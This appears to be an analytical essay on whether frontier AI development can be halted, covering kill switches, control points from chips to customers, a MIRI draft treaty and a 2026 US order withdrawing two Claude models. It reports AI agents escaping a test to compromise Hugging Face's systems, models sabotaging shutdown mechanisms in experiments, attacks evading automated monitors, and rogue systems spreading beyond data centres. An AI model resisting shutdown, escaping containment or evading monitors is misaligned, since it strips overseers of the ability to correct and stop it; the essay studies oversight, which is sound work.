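# Can frontier AI development be halted by a single control? Shutdown powers and distributed oversight

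## What a halt would have to stop, and who controls each part

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Until 2026, it was mostly specialists who discussed whether and how anyone could halt the development of such models. In July of that year, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) broke out of a test at OpenAI and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of rival companies quickly backed him. His co-founder Jack Clark then suggested mandatory kill switches, as Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026). A bill to require such switches was already before Congress, and on 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom of California set up an expert panel whose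 remit includes kill switches, according to The Indian Express (2026).

Much of the debate conflates a kill switch with a halt. A kill switch quickly stops or restricts a particular AI system, while a halt stops frontier AI development as a whole, across developers and countries. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but that a global one would be almost impossible. A single decisive control would be one mechanism or decision-maker whose action alone brought about a halt. Under distributed oversight, several bodies each control or check a different stage of development and use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation, uses the capitalised term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of carrying out a halt on demand.

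### From the chip to the customer

Training and running frontier models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, which few companies make. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* reports that researchers argued in 2024 that chips are the best choke point, partly because so few companies made them, namely Nvidia, AMD and Intel. A chip maker can refuse to sell chips and a government can block their export, but neither step affects chips that a developer has already installed. The number of suppliers may also grow. OpenAI's *the full stack behind abundant intelligence* describes Jalapeño, a working chip of the company's own, alongside the accelerators it gets from partners.

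The chips go into data centres, where the operator, which may be the developer or a cloud company that rents out machines, can cut the power or the network connection. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that the control could be built into the chip, which would work only while some authority kept sending it a message every minute. A shutdown by one operator may not be enough, however, because large AI systems run across many data centres around the world and, according to The Indian Express, these sites have backup systems to save work during an outage.

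A training run is the computation that produces a model or changes its abilities. The developer's own staff start and stop it, and nobody else need know about it unless someone monitors the data centre or the law requires a report. Rules for this stage often apply only to training runs or models above a compute threshold, which is an amount of computation measured in FLOPs (individual arithmetic operations). *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists such thresholds among the capacities that a halt would need, along with thresholds for measured abilities and criteria for deciding which data centres to monitor.

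A training run produces a set of numbers called model weights. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, so switching off the servers leaves the model intact. Courts and agencies have ordered companies to delete models that they built unlawfully, as Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions stop dangerous machines. But deletion eliminates the model only if the company holds every copy. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

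Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. The developer has nearly all the control at this stage, and the model can already do damage. The Hugging Face intrusion came out of an internal test, so a law that applied only from the day of release would not have covered it.

The developer chooses the date of a public release and often its audience. In a staged release, it makes the model available to successively larger groups, with a decision before each step. Governments can intervene by informal request, by order, or through a licence, which a developer must obtain before starting an activity and which the authority can refuse or withdraw. Buyers can also be part of the control. *Building an Off Switch for AI* (Hadfield, 2023) proposed a national register of models and a ban on buying or selling the services of an unregistered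 one. Removing a model from the register would cut it off from every law-abiding customer. Company lawyers and compliance departments would do most of the enforcement, much as banks already check who their clients are.

Customers usually do not own the machines used for inference, the running of a trained model to get outputs or actions, but they often supply the accounts and passwords through which the model acts. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. For agents in general, Perez concludes that the developer, the business deploying the agent and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it.

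### Four different targets

An order to "stop the AI" could mean stopping a running agent, a deployed model, a training run or the whole field. Stopping one of these can leave the others almost unaffected.

For a running agent, the clearest example is Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026. A month earlier, Perez had found no frontier developer whose published safety framework provides for halting a model already running. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps. A research job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier, which it attaches to every request it sends to a model. Before answering, the engine that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. Once a person or a monitoring system has marked the job as stopped, the engine refuses its requests, and the model produces nothing more for it. The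 Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports that this takes at most 35 seconds, a delay OpenAI attributes to a cache in the permission system. The job's own code keeps running, and the same model can still serve every other job.

One reason to put such a switch outside the agent is that some models have resisted shutdown in tests. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, with over 100,000 trials across thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The scenarios were artificial, and the rate of shutdown resistance was closer to 16% on a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks. Either way, a model's output becomes an action only when another program carries it out, and whoever controls that program can revoke its access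 whatever the model produces.

A deployed model is a larger target for a halt. In June 2026, under a US government order, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all customers. It kept the weights, trained a new safety filter, and finished restoring access on 1 July. According to Perez, Anthropic argued that other public models had comparable capability. The withdrawal took two products out of use for under three weeks, but Anthropic could still train models and its competitors' models remained available.

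Stopping a training run affects future development, though perhaps only one part of it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned run. Smaller training jobs and evaluations continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

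Figures from another restriction show how quickly a lab can reassign idle machines. On 7 August OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure environments because of its possible hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that over the following week, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% while computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Those numbers imply that Astra-class work had accounted for roughly a quarter of the computing in the comparison, and that the total fell by just over 2%.

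A halt of the whole field would have to reach every developer and keep anyone from using the idled machines for another project. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports that the British government rejected a kill-switch amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords. The government argued that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. But even if every country obeyed a worldwide limit on the size of training runs, existing models would stay in service and agents already running would continue to run.

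### Levels, owners and actions

In November 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji. It describes several "intervention levels" where a kill switch could sit, from the hardware and buildings that an AI system needs to the software and network connections through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with technical control of the switch and the ability to carry out an order. An intervention owner may be neither the developer of the technology nor the company that owns it.

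The actions available at each level range from narrow to broad. A network's owner can temporarily block a single address or cut the connections among many. A data centre's owner can disconnect one chip or the entire site. Broader actions do more collateral damage, so the right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model, the provider can filter the criminal's address or restrict the account. If an agent has escaped from a test without its operator's knowledge, several owners may need to take broad actions at once.

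Feldgoise and colleagues list what anyone issuing a shutdown order may need to find out: where the incident comes from, which mechanism or combination of mechanisms would stop it with the least disruption, who owns them and how to reach those owners, and how to verify that the intervention worked. The origin can be the hardest to establish. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. Until then, an official would not have known which developer to order to act.

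The scheme is useful for incidents, where the aim is to find the smallest action that ends one event. But a halt has no single event to match, and it needs broad action from many owners at once, including owners whose systems have caused no incident.

Past incidents also suggest that when an AI system is stopped, it is usually by an organisation with the authority and opportunity to act, rather than by a literal switch. Perez had two language models from rival developers classify about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central. In about 80% of these, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by developers or other private institutions, 58 were orders from agencies or executives, 41 came from courts, 34 came from platforms or cloud providers, and 32 came from technical cut-offs inside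 the system. The catalogue over-represents failures because harms that were quietly prevented are less likely to enter it, so these figures don't show how often AI in general gets stopped, but they do give some evidence of who stops it.

### What a chemical plant has that AI lacks

Feldgoise and colleagues point to refineries and chemical plants as places where emergency shutdown is standard practice. Cutting a plant's power without a planned shutdown can be dangerous, because the plant may hold material under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and a sudden stop can cause a release. Perez explains that designers fix the order of shutdown in advance and build protection in layers. An operator first responds to an alarm. If a reading still crosses a set threshold, a "safety instrumented system" of sensors, logic and valves brings the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical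 containment provide further protection if that system fails. Plants are also commonly designed so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards the safe state. OpenAI built Control Room on a similar principle, so model output stops if the service itself goes down.

US federal law assigns emergency shutdown to qualified operators. In California's refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the operator in charge of the unit may order one. Perez compares this kind of plant with AI agents on four points.

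| | Chemical plant | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| What a stop can reach | One process, in a planned sequence | Parts of a system; activity may continue elsewhere, and earlier effects remain |
| Who may stop it | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part |
| What evidence triggers a stop | Thresholds that standards and operating licences set beforehand | Largely the regulated company's own judgment |
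| Whose knowledge counts | Certified experts and officials | Developer, deployer and user each know a fragment |

Knowing the process and who owns it does not guarantee a good outcome. In 2014, control-room staff at DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas misread several alarms, and four workers died. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram its safety controllers. A powerful switch built into AI hardware could be attacked in a similar way.

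The comparison is also limited by scale, because an emergency shutdown stops a single plant, not the whole chemical industry. A company could use the method for its own agents and deployed models by setting thresholds, shutdown sequences and responsible staff in advance. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for competing developers in several countries.

### The arithmetic of shared control

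Two simple formulas show how much it matters whether a control needs every party to cooperate or only one to object. The probabilities here are illustrative, not estimates.

If a halt requires all n developers to comply, and each does so independently with probability q, the halt succeeds with probability q^n. With ten developers and q = 0.9, that is about 0.35. For the halt to have a 0.9 chance of success, q would have to be about 0.99.

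Suppose that n reviewers examine a model before release, that any one of them can block it, and that each independently catches a given fault with probability r. They all miss it with probability (1 − r)^n, so at least one catches it with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n. If three reviewers each have a 0.6 chance of catching the fault, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4^3, or about 0.94.

Both results depend heavily on the assumption that developers decide independently. But developers watch one another, and Vermeer told Hall that shutting a system down puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage, which is presumably greater when rivals keep going. If all ten developers would either comply or refuse together, the chance of success is 0.9 rather than 0.35. But one conspicuous refusal could lower the other developers' q, in which case the calculation with a fixed q is too optimistic.

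Assuming that reviewers miss faults independently tends to overstate how many they catch. If all three miss exactly the same faults, together they catch 60%, no more than one reviewer would. If they share their blind spots on half of all faults and judge the other half independently, they catch about 77%. The incident study provides some evidence of shared blind spots. Perez re-examined 24 cases on which his two language models had agreed, and corrected five. He had picked hard cases, so that rate can't be applied to the whole set, but the models had agreed on those five wrong answers even though they came from different companies and couldn't see each other's answers.

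Repeating the same check helps even less. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials, and Axios reports that 20 escaped detection every time and only eight were caught every time. The average detection rate was therefore at least 0.23 per trial. If the trials were independent at that rate, about three of the 40 attacks would be expected to escape all ten, rather than the 20 that did.

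Giving every reviewer a veto also makes it more likely that a sound model is blocked. If each of three independent reviewers wrongly blocks a sound model with probability 0.1, the model is blocked about 27% of the time. Catching a fault in one release, which the second formula measures, does not stop other releases or other developers. If the aim is a halt, a good score on that formula therefore cannot make up for a poor score on the first.

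### Five questions for any proposed control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a shutdown mechanism as most useful within a wider plan, one that identifies what to stop, who can authorise it, how other components will respond and which functions must continue. Perez adds the speed of a stop and the means of contesting it. Together they suggest five questions that work equally well for a chip embargo, a court order or a company's own pause:

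- What does the control stop?
- Who decides to use it?
- How fast does it take effect?
- What carries on?
- Who can correct a wrong decision?

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, which Perez also examines, suggests what good answers would look like. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred American operators from flying the aircraft and closed US airspace to it. The agency acted under its own emergency power, before anyone had established the cause. The order took effect at once, although aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. Airlines could keep flying other types. The agency lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the repairs every aircraft needed before flying again.

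Courts can also correct overly broad halts, with mixed results. In 2010 a federal judge blocked a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling as too broad, but the Interior Department replaced it with another that had the same effect.

Even for the 737 MAX, no single authority grounded the aircraft everywhere. China acted on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March and the United States on 13 March.

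## The proposal for an internationally agreed off switch

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of one another using powers they already had. Governments have no comparable arrangement for frontier AI. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has tried to design one, and has written a case for being able to halt development on demand and a draft treaty for doing so.

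The team worries mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks. It believes developers don't know how to give such a system the goals they intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. It also believes a superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably cause human extinction. Many people reject one or both of these claims, so part of the team's case is meant to persuade them too.

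### The capacity and its use

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes the Off Switch, the capacity to stop, from the Halt, the use of that capacity. The Halt would be a global moratorium on dangerous AI development and deployment. Governments would enforce it together until they had good reason to think that work could resume safely, which might take decades.

The infrastructure would have to work on three time scales. In an emergency, authorities would shut down a rogue system or project. A short pause would then give governments time to set up something more durable, and a long moratorium would give researchers time to solve the underlying problems. Barnett and Scher regard the long moratorium as key, because emergency measures alone would not give the field time to mature.

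They argue that even people who doubt the need for a halt should support building the capacity for one early. No one can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, and the infrastructure could take years to build, so governments that wait until they agree on the danger may be unable to act on it. Building the capacity commits nobody to using it, and the same ability to monitor and restrict AI would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

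This argument is persuasive for the less demanding parts of the infrastructure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sketches a staged approach that starts with joint declarations, research on verification, secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs. A government that thinks a halt is unnecessary would lose little by agreeing to these steps, and the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would fit among them.

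The argument is weaker for the expensive parts of the proposal. Governments can't stop training at short notice unless they already know where the chips are and have inspectors who can reach them. Chip registers, inspections and perhaps remote shutdown mechanisms would therefore have to operate before any halt. They would cost money and could be misused even if no government ever called for a halt.

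### Four scenarios

Barnett and Scher compare the Off Switch and Halt with three other ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI.

In the Light-Touch scenario, companies make the main decisions and governments rarely intervene. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the scenarios, still described the world this way in April 2026. Barnett and Scher expected governments to become more involved as AI gained military and economic importance, and the June order against two Claude models is consistent with that.

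In the US National Project scenario, the American government races to build superintelligence before China and uses it to gain control over AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher draw this scenario from earlier writing by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei. It requires the United States to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid war and control the superintelligence it builds.

In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, the United States and China each keep the other's AI below a dangerous level by threatening to disrupt its projects. The scenario resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues. This arrangement is stable only while each side can see what the other is doing and can interfere before the other gains a decisive advantage.

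Barnett and Scher rate the four scenarios on four risks. "Lock-in" means that harmful conditions, such as a global authoritarian regime, become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

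The Halt has the lowest or joint-lowest rating in every column. But the ratings are the judgments of two researchers who favour a halt, and they follow mainly from how the scenarios are described. Barnett and Scher seem to have rated the Halt on the assumption that it works. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but the table has no row for a failed attempt.

A government choosing a policy needs to know the risk of attempting a halt. Suppose the attempt succeeds with probability p. Let H be the risk of catastrophe under a successful halt, F the risk after a failed one, and L the risk under Light-Touch. Attempting a halt is safer than Light-Touch if

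p × H + (1 − p) × F < L.

If a failed attempt returns the world to Light-Touch, then F equals L, and any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile on this measure. Failure could also leave the world worse off, for example by driving development into secret military projects. If, for illustration, H is 5% and L is 20%, then with F at 25% the attempt reduces risk when p is above one in four. With F at 50%, p has to be above two in three. The claim that only a halt keeps risk acceptable therefore depends on the chance of success and the consequences of failure, as well as on how dangerous the alternatives are.

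### The premises and the replies to them

Barnett and Scher list the assumptions behind their plan. The most contested is probably that advanced AI will arrive within years or decades and that alignment is hard enough to make such AI a serious extinction risk. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans at all tasks. This shows considerable concern, though most respondents did not put the chance that high.

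The team replies that even a 10% risk would be intolerable in any other field, and that nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely. This is a good answer to anyone who accepts the 10% estimate, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks such estimates have no sound basis and who would be giving up the benefits of more capable AI for decades.

Others accept the danger but favour different remedies. OpenAI's former Superalignment team hoped to automate alignment research, and the approach remains a focus at Anthropic. If it works, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment, and that any strong enough may be too dangerous to trust with it. Advocates of "defensive acceleration", an idea Barnett and Scher trace to Vitalik Buterin, want to develop protective technologies faster than offensive ones. Barnett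 and Scher doubt that this would work for biological weapons, which seem much easier to make than to defend against.

Supporters of a US national project can argue that someone will build superintelligence and that it had better be the United States. Barnett and Scher assume that nobody wins a race to build it, since a misaligned system would be equally deadly whoever built it. Their conclusion follows if alignment remains unsolved, but if alignment turns out to be manageable, it matters a great deal who builds superintelligence first, and it becomes much harder to persuade Washington to accept a halt that gives up the American lead.

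Finally, a halt has to be feasible, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. They also agree with part of the British government's objection to kill switches, that domestic restrictions leave foreign developers free to continue. By their estimate, a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before another developer reached the frontier. Their plan therefore has to cover every country, which makes it very hard to carry out.

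### The controls that a halt would need

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by members of the same team, breaks the Off Switch down into 35 interventions in six groups. It considers three activities that governments might need to restrict: training, inference and post-training (further training of an existing model). It also grades each intervention's technological readiness, where "high" means that no technological hurdle remains and "low" means that no working prototype exists.

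The table sets out the six groups. The column on dependencies combines the paper's explanations with what each measure presupposes.

| Group and examples | What it restricts | What it depends on | High / medium / low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location: tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Large-scale training and inference, by showing where they can take place | Sales records, access to sites | 3 / 1 / 1 |
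| Chip manufacturing: controlling equipment, inspecting or closing factories | Growth in the capacity for training and inference | Finding every advanced factory | 2 / 2 / 1 |
| Monitoring of computing: thresholds, data-centre checks, chips that cannot train efficiently | Training above a limit and, with closer checks, post-training and inference | Chip location, and factory checks if the control is inside the chip | 2 / 3 / 3 |
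| Other monitoring: mandatory reports, outside tests, whistleblowers, espionage | Hidden development of dangerous capabilities | Access to developers, agreed definitions of danger | 4 / 2 / 1 |
| Limits on proliferation: securing weights, restricting open release | Inference and post-training by outsiders | Action before a leak or release | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Research: tracking key researchers, banning some work on algorithms | Advances that make small training runs more powerful | A workable definition of the banned research | 2 / 2 / 0 |

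The order in which governments act matters a great deal, because inspectors have to find chips before they can monitor them, and a limit on training does little good once a dangerous model exists. At that point, authorities would have to restrict inference too. If the model's weights had also leaked, the restrictions might need to cover personal computers, which the proposal is meant to leave alone.

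Fifteen of the 35 interventions have a high grade for technical readiness. The grade doesn't account for legal or political objections, so espionage and the tracking of key researchers both count as ready. The eight interventions with a low grade include most of the controls that would be built into chips. Until those controls exist, a halt would depend heavily on on-site visits.

The authors match the interventions to five plans, three by other writers and two of their own. Of the five, their Chip Production Moratorium comes closest to a single decisive control. It would stop the production of new advanced AI chips worldwide, and rival states could verify the halt for themselves because chip factories are large, expensive and few. The authors suggest that one country could impose it alone as a last resort. But existing chips would keep running, and the authors expected the world's AI computing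 power to grow tenfold in two years, so delaying the moratorium would leave more computing power outside it.

Their emergency measures have a similar gap. If a rogue system is confined to data centres, shutting it down is technically fairly simple. If it has spread to personal computers, the remaining options include shutting down parts of the power grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. The authors are unsure whether even these would work.

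### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues turn many of these controls into a treaty with fifteen articles. They describe the numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise:

- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** states ban all new training runs.
- **Above 10^23 FLOP:** states ban post-training runs, including any further training of models that predate the agreement.
- **Above 10^22 FLOP, up to those limits:** developers report the run in advance, use only approved techniques, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
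- **Below 10^22 FLOP:** developers need no approval.
- **More than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity:** owners keep the chips in a declared facility under monitoring. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Many existing models took more computation to train than the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could continue to use those models. The agreement also allows exemptions for activities such as safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Most existing AI services would continue, but the development of more capable general-purpose models would stop.

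The limit on unmonitored hardware follows from how long a training run takes, which is its total FLOP divided by the combined speed of its chips. Under optimistic assumptions, an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. A small cluster could therefore cross the reporting threshold unnoticed, but could not easily complete a banned run.

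Limits on training alone would not be enough, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. The draft therefore restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training across scattered machines, chip manufacturing and more efficient AI chips. An international body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which could continue under supervision, and "prohibited" research, which states could not fund, publish or teach. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. The boundary could be hard to draw, since a method developed for one application may also improve general models.

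An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor their use and propose changes to the limits. The Council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

The Off Switch would consist of many controls, operated by different companies and government bodies. Chip makers would report what they produce, and data-centre operators would admit inspectors. National agencies would police research, and customs officers would hold back exports. Only the decision to halt would be a single step, and even that would take at least two governments. The Off Switch would also take effect slowly. States would have 120 days to find all the larger clusters and move them into declared facilities, though under the proposal's schedule the smallest of these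 clusters would not be registered until the second year.

### Inspection between rivals

Neither the United States nor China would trust the other's word, so much of the draft concerns verification. The largest data centres are easy to find because they use so much power. One H100 chip uses about as much as an average American home, so a site with tens of thousands of them uses as much as a town. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They also believe smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

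Inspectors would also have to work out what the chips are doing. One method is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, because large training runs need far more communication than inference does. Another is to rerun a sample of the declared work elsewhere and compare the results. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) told an audience that such methods were at an early stage and called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. A few people with ordinary computers could do some of the banned research without satellites detecting them.

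If a country suspected cheating, it could ask for a "challenge inspection". The suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's order. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence services, which is why the agreement protects satellite surveillance and whistleblowers.

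Even 24 hours may be too long, because a secret site with 100,000 H100s could reach the 10^24 limit in under three hours. Crossing the limit would not in itself be catastrophic, since the proposal sets it below the level it treats as dangerous, and a run 100 times larger would take such a site about 12 days. Still, the system would depend on finding large facilities during construction rather than catching a training run in progress.

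### Breaches and states that stay out

A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. Here too, each founding member of the Council could block a finding against itself.

As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These actions would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the state taking them would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. Other members would agree not to retaliate, and the Council would review the actions afterwards.

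States outside the agreement would face many of the same restrictions. Members would generally refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making equipment, but these states could still rent monitored computing power. Members could also take Protective Actions against them. A state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its larger clusters. It could still be attacked if it resumed dangerous work.

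A halt needs every capable developer to comply, and these measures put pressure on those that refuse. They also bring back some of the danger in the Threat of Sabotage scenario, which Barnett and Scher say carries a high risk of war. Clear rules might reduce misunderstandings among members, but a country outside the agreement would not have promised to refrain from retaliating, and it might have nuclear weapons.

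### How far the arms-control comparison goes

Scher and colleagues offer a precedent for almost every part of the draft. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty capped the size of warships and required its members to scrap existing ones. The START I treaty led to hundreds of inspections of American and Soviet nuclear forces in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities with the help of more than 1,400 cameras. The draft's procedure for challenge inspections comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

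The authors concede that these examples show only that states can adopt such measures, not that they would work for AI. Scher's talk lists several differences. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. The features that make AI useful also make it dangerous, and there is no general agreement that it is dangerous at all. Far more money is also at stake. Scher contrasts Nvidia's stock value of $4 trillion with the roughly $10 billion market for CFCs, the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol phased out to protect the ozone layer. These figures measure different things, but he puts the real gap at about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold.

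He sees one difference that favours a treaty. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else. This would give governments a powerful reason to comply, but only if they believed it. A government that expected to control superintelligence would see it as the greatest strategic prize in history.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. Most people would call that a partial success, but a similar record for AI would be a failure by the standard of the MIRI team, which believes that a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal. Earlier negotiators also left out what they could not check, as when the 1963 test-ban treaty permitted underground nuclear tests because they were hard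 to detect. The AI agreement has to include a research ban, even though it is hard to verify, because training limits would become steadily less effective without one. The precedents therefore support the individual mechanisms more than the plan as a whole.

### Error, capture and lasting power

The authority at the centre of this plan could make mistakes. Its thresholds are based on computation, since no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained. A limit could be too loose and miss a dangerous model, or too strict and block useful ones for years. In an urgent case, the Director-General, who heads the Technical Body, could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This is a sensible protection against hasty decisions, but long-standing mistakes would be harder to fix because either Council member could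 veto a correction.

The rules for ending the halt have a similar problem, because some of the evidence for ending it may be impossible to collect while it lasts. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers had built a record of success over several years. But they also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, which researchers would not be allowed to train.

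Capture is a risk because the states that run the system would also be the main competitors in AI development. A company in India or France that wanted to do a medium-sized training run would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and would have to give the Technical Body supervised access to its code and data. The United States or China could refuse approval for commercial reasons. The draft also allows lighter physical inspection of sites that are sensitive for national security, which could benefit American and Chinese military projects.

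The team acknowledges that governments could abuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends, but argues that the current path is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. It proposes narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. How convincing this is depends on the earlier premises. Anyone who expects superintelligence soon will see the agreement as preventing a far greater concentration of power than it creates, while others will see it as concentrating power now to avoid a speculative danger. The team's own assessments also vary. Barnett and Scher rate the lock-in risk of a halt as medium, the same as for Light-Touch, while MIRI later called it "relatively low" if countries build the switch together.

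The draft gives states outside the Council few remedies and provides no independent court. These states could raise complaints and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council would decide the complaints. The agreement has no end date, and only the Council could amend it. Adding members to the Council would spread its power, but under the consensus rule each new member would gain a veto, including over lifting a limit that had turned out to be wrong.

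## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary needed only a single letter to remove two frontier models from use worldwide within hours. This is probably the clearest case so far of a government switching off frontier models. Under MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, a halt could begin only if the United States and China both agreed.

### From launch to withdrawal

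Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic therefore offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, while Fable 5 was for general use. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like help with hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a model to the public.

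At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the company would need a licence "until further notice" to export either model anywhere in the world or to transfer it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The rule covered foreign nationals living in the United States without permanent residency, including some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

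The letter left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and, as the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka notes, did not collect that information from its users, so it disabled both models for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

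Talks began at once, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for some users of Mythos 5. His second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Quartz (2026) put the list at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies.

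Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the main concern was who might get access, since the government could check a list of 100 organisations but not the general public. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

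### How an "is-informed" letter works

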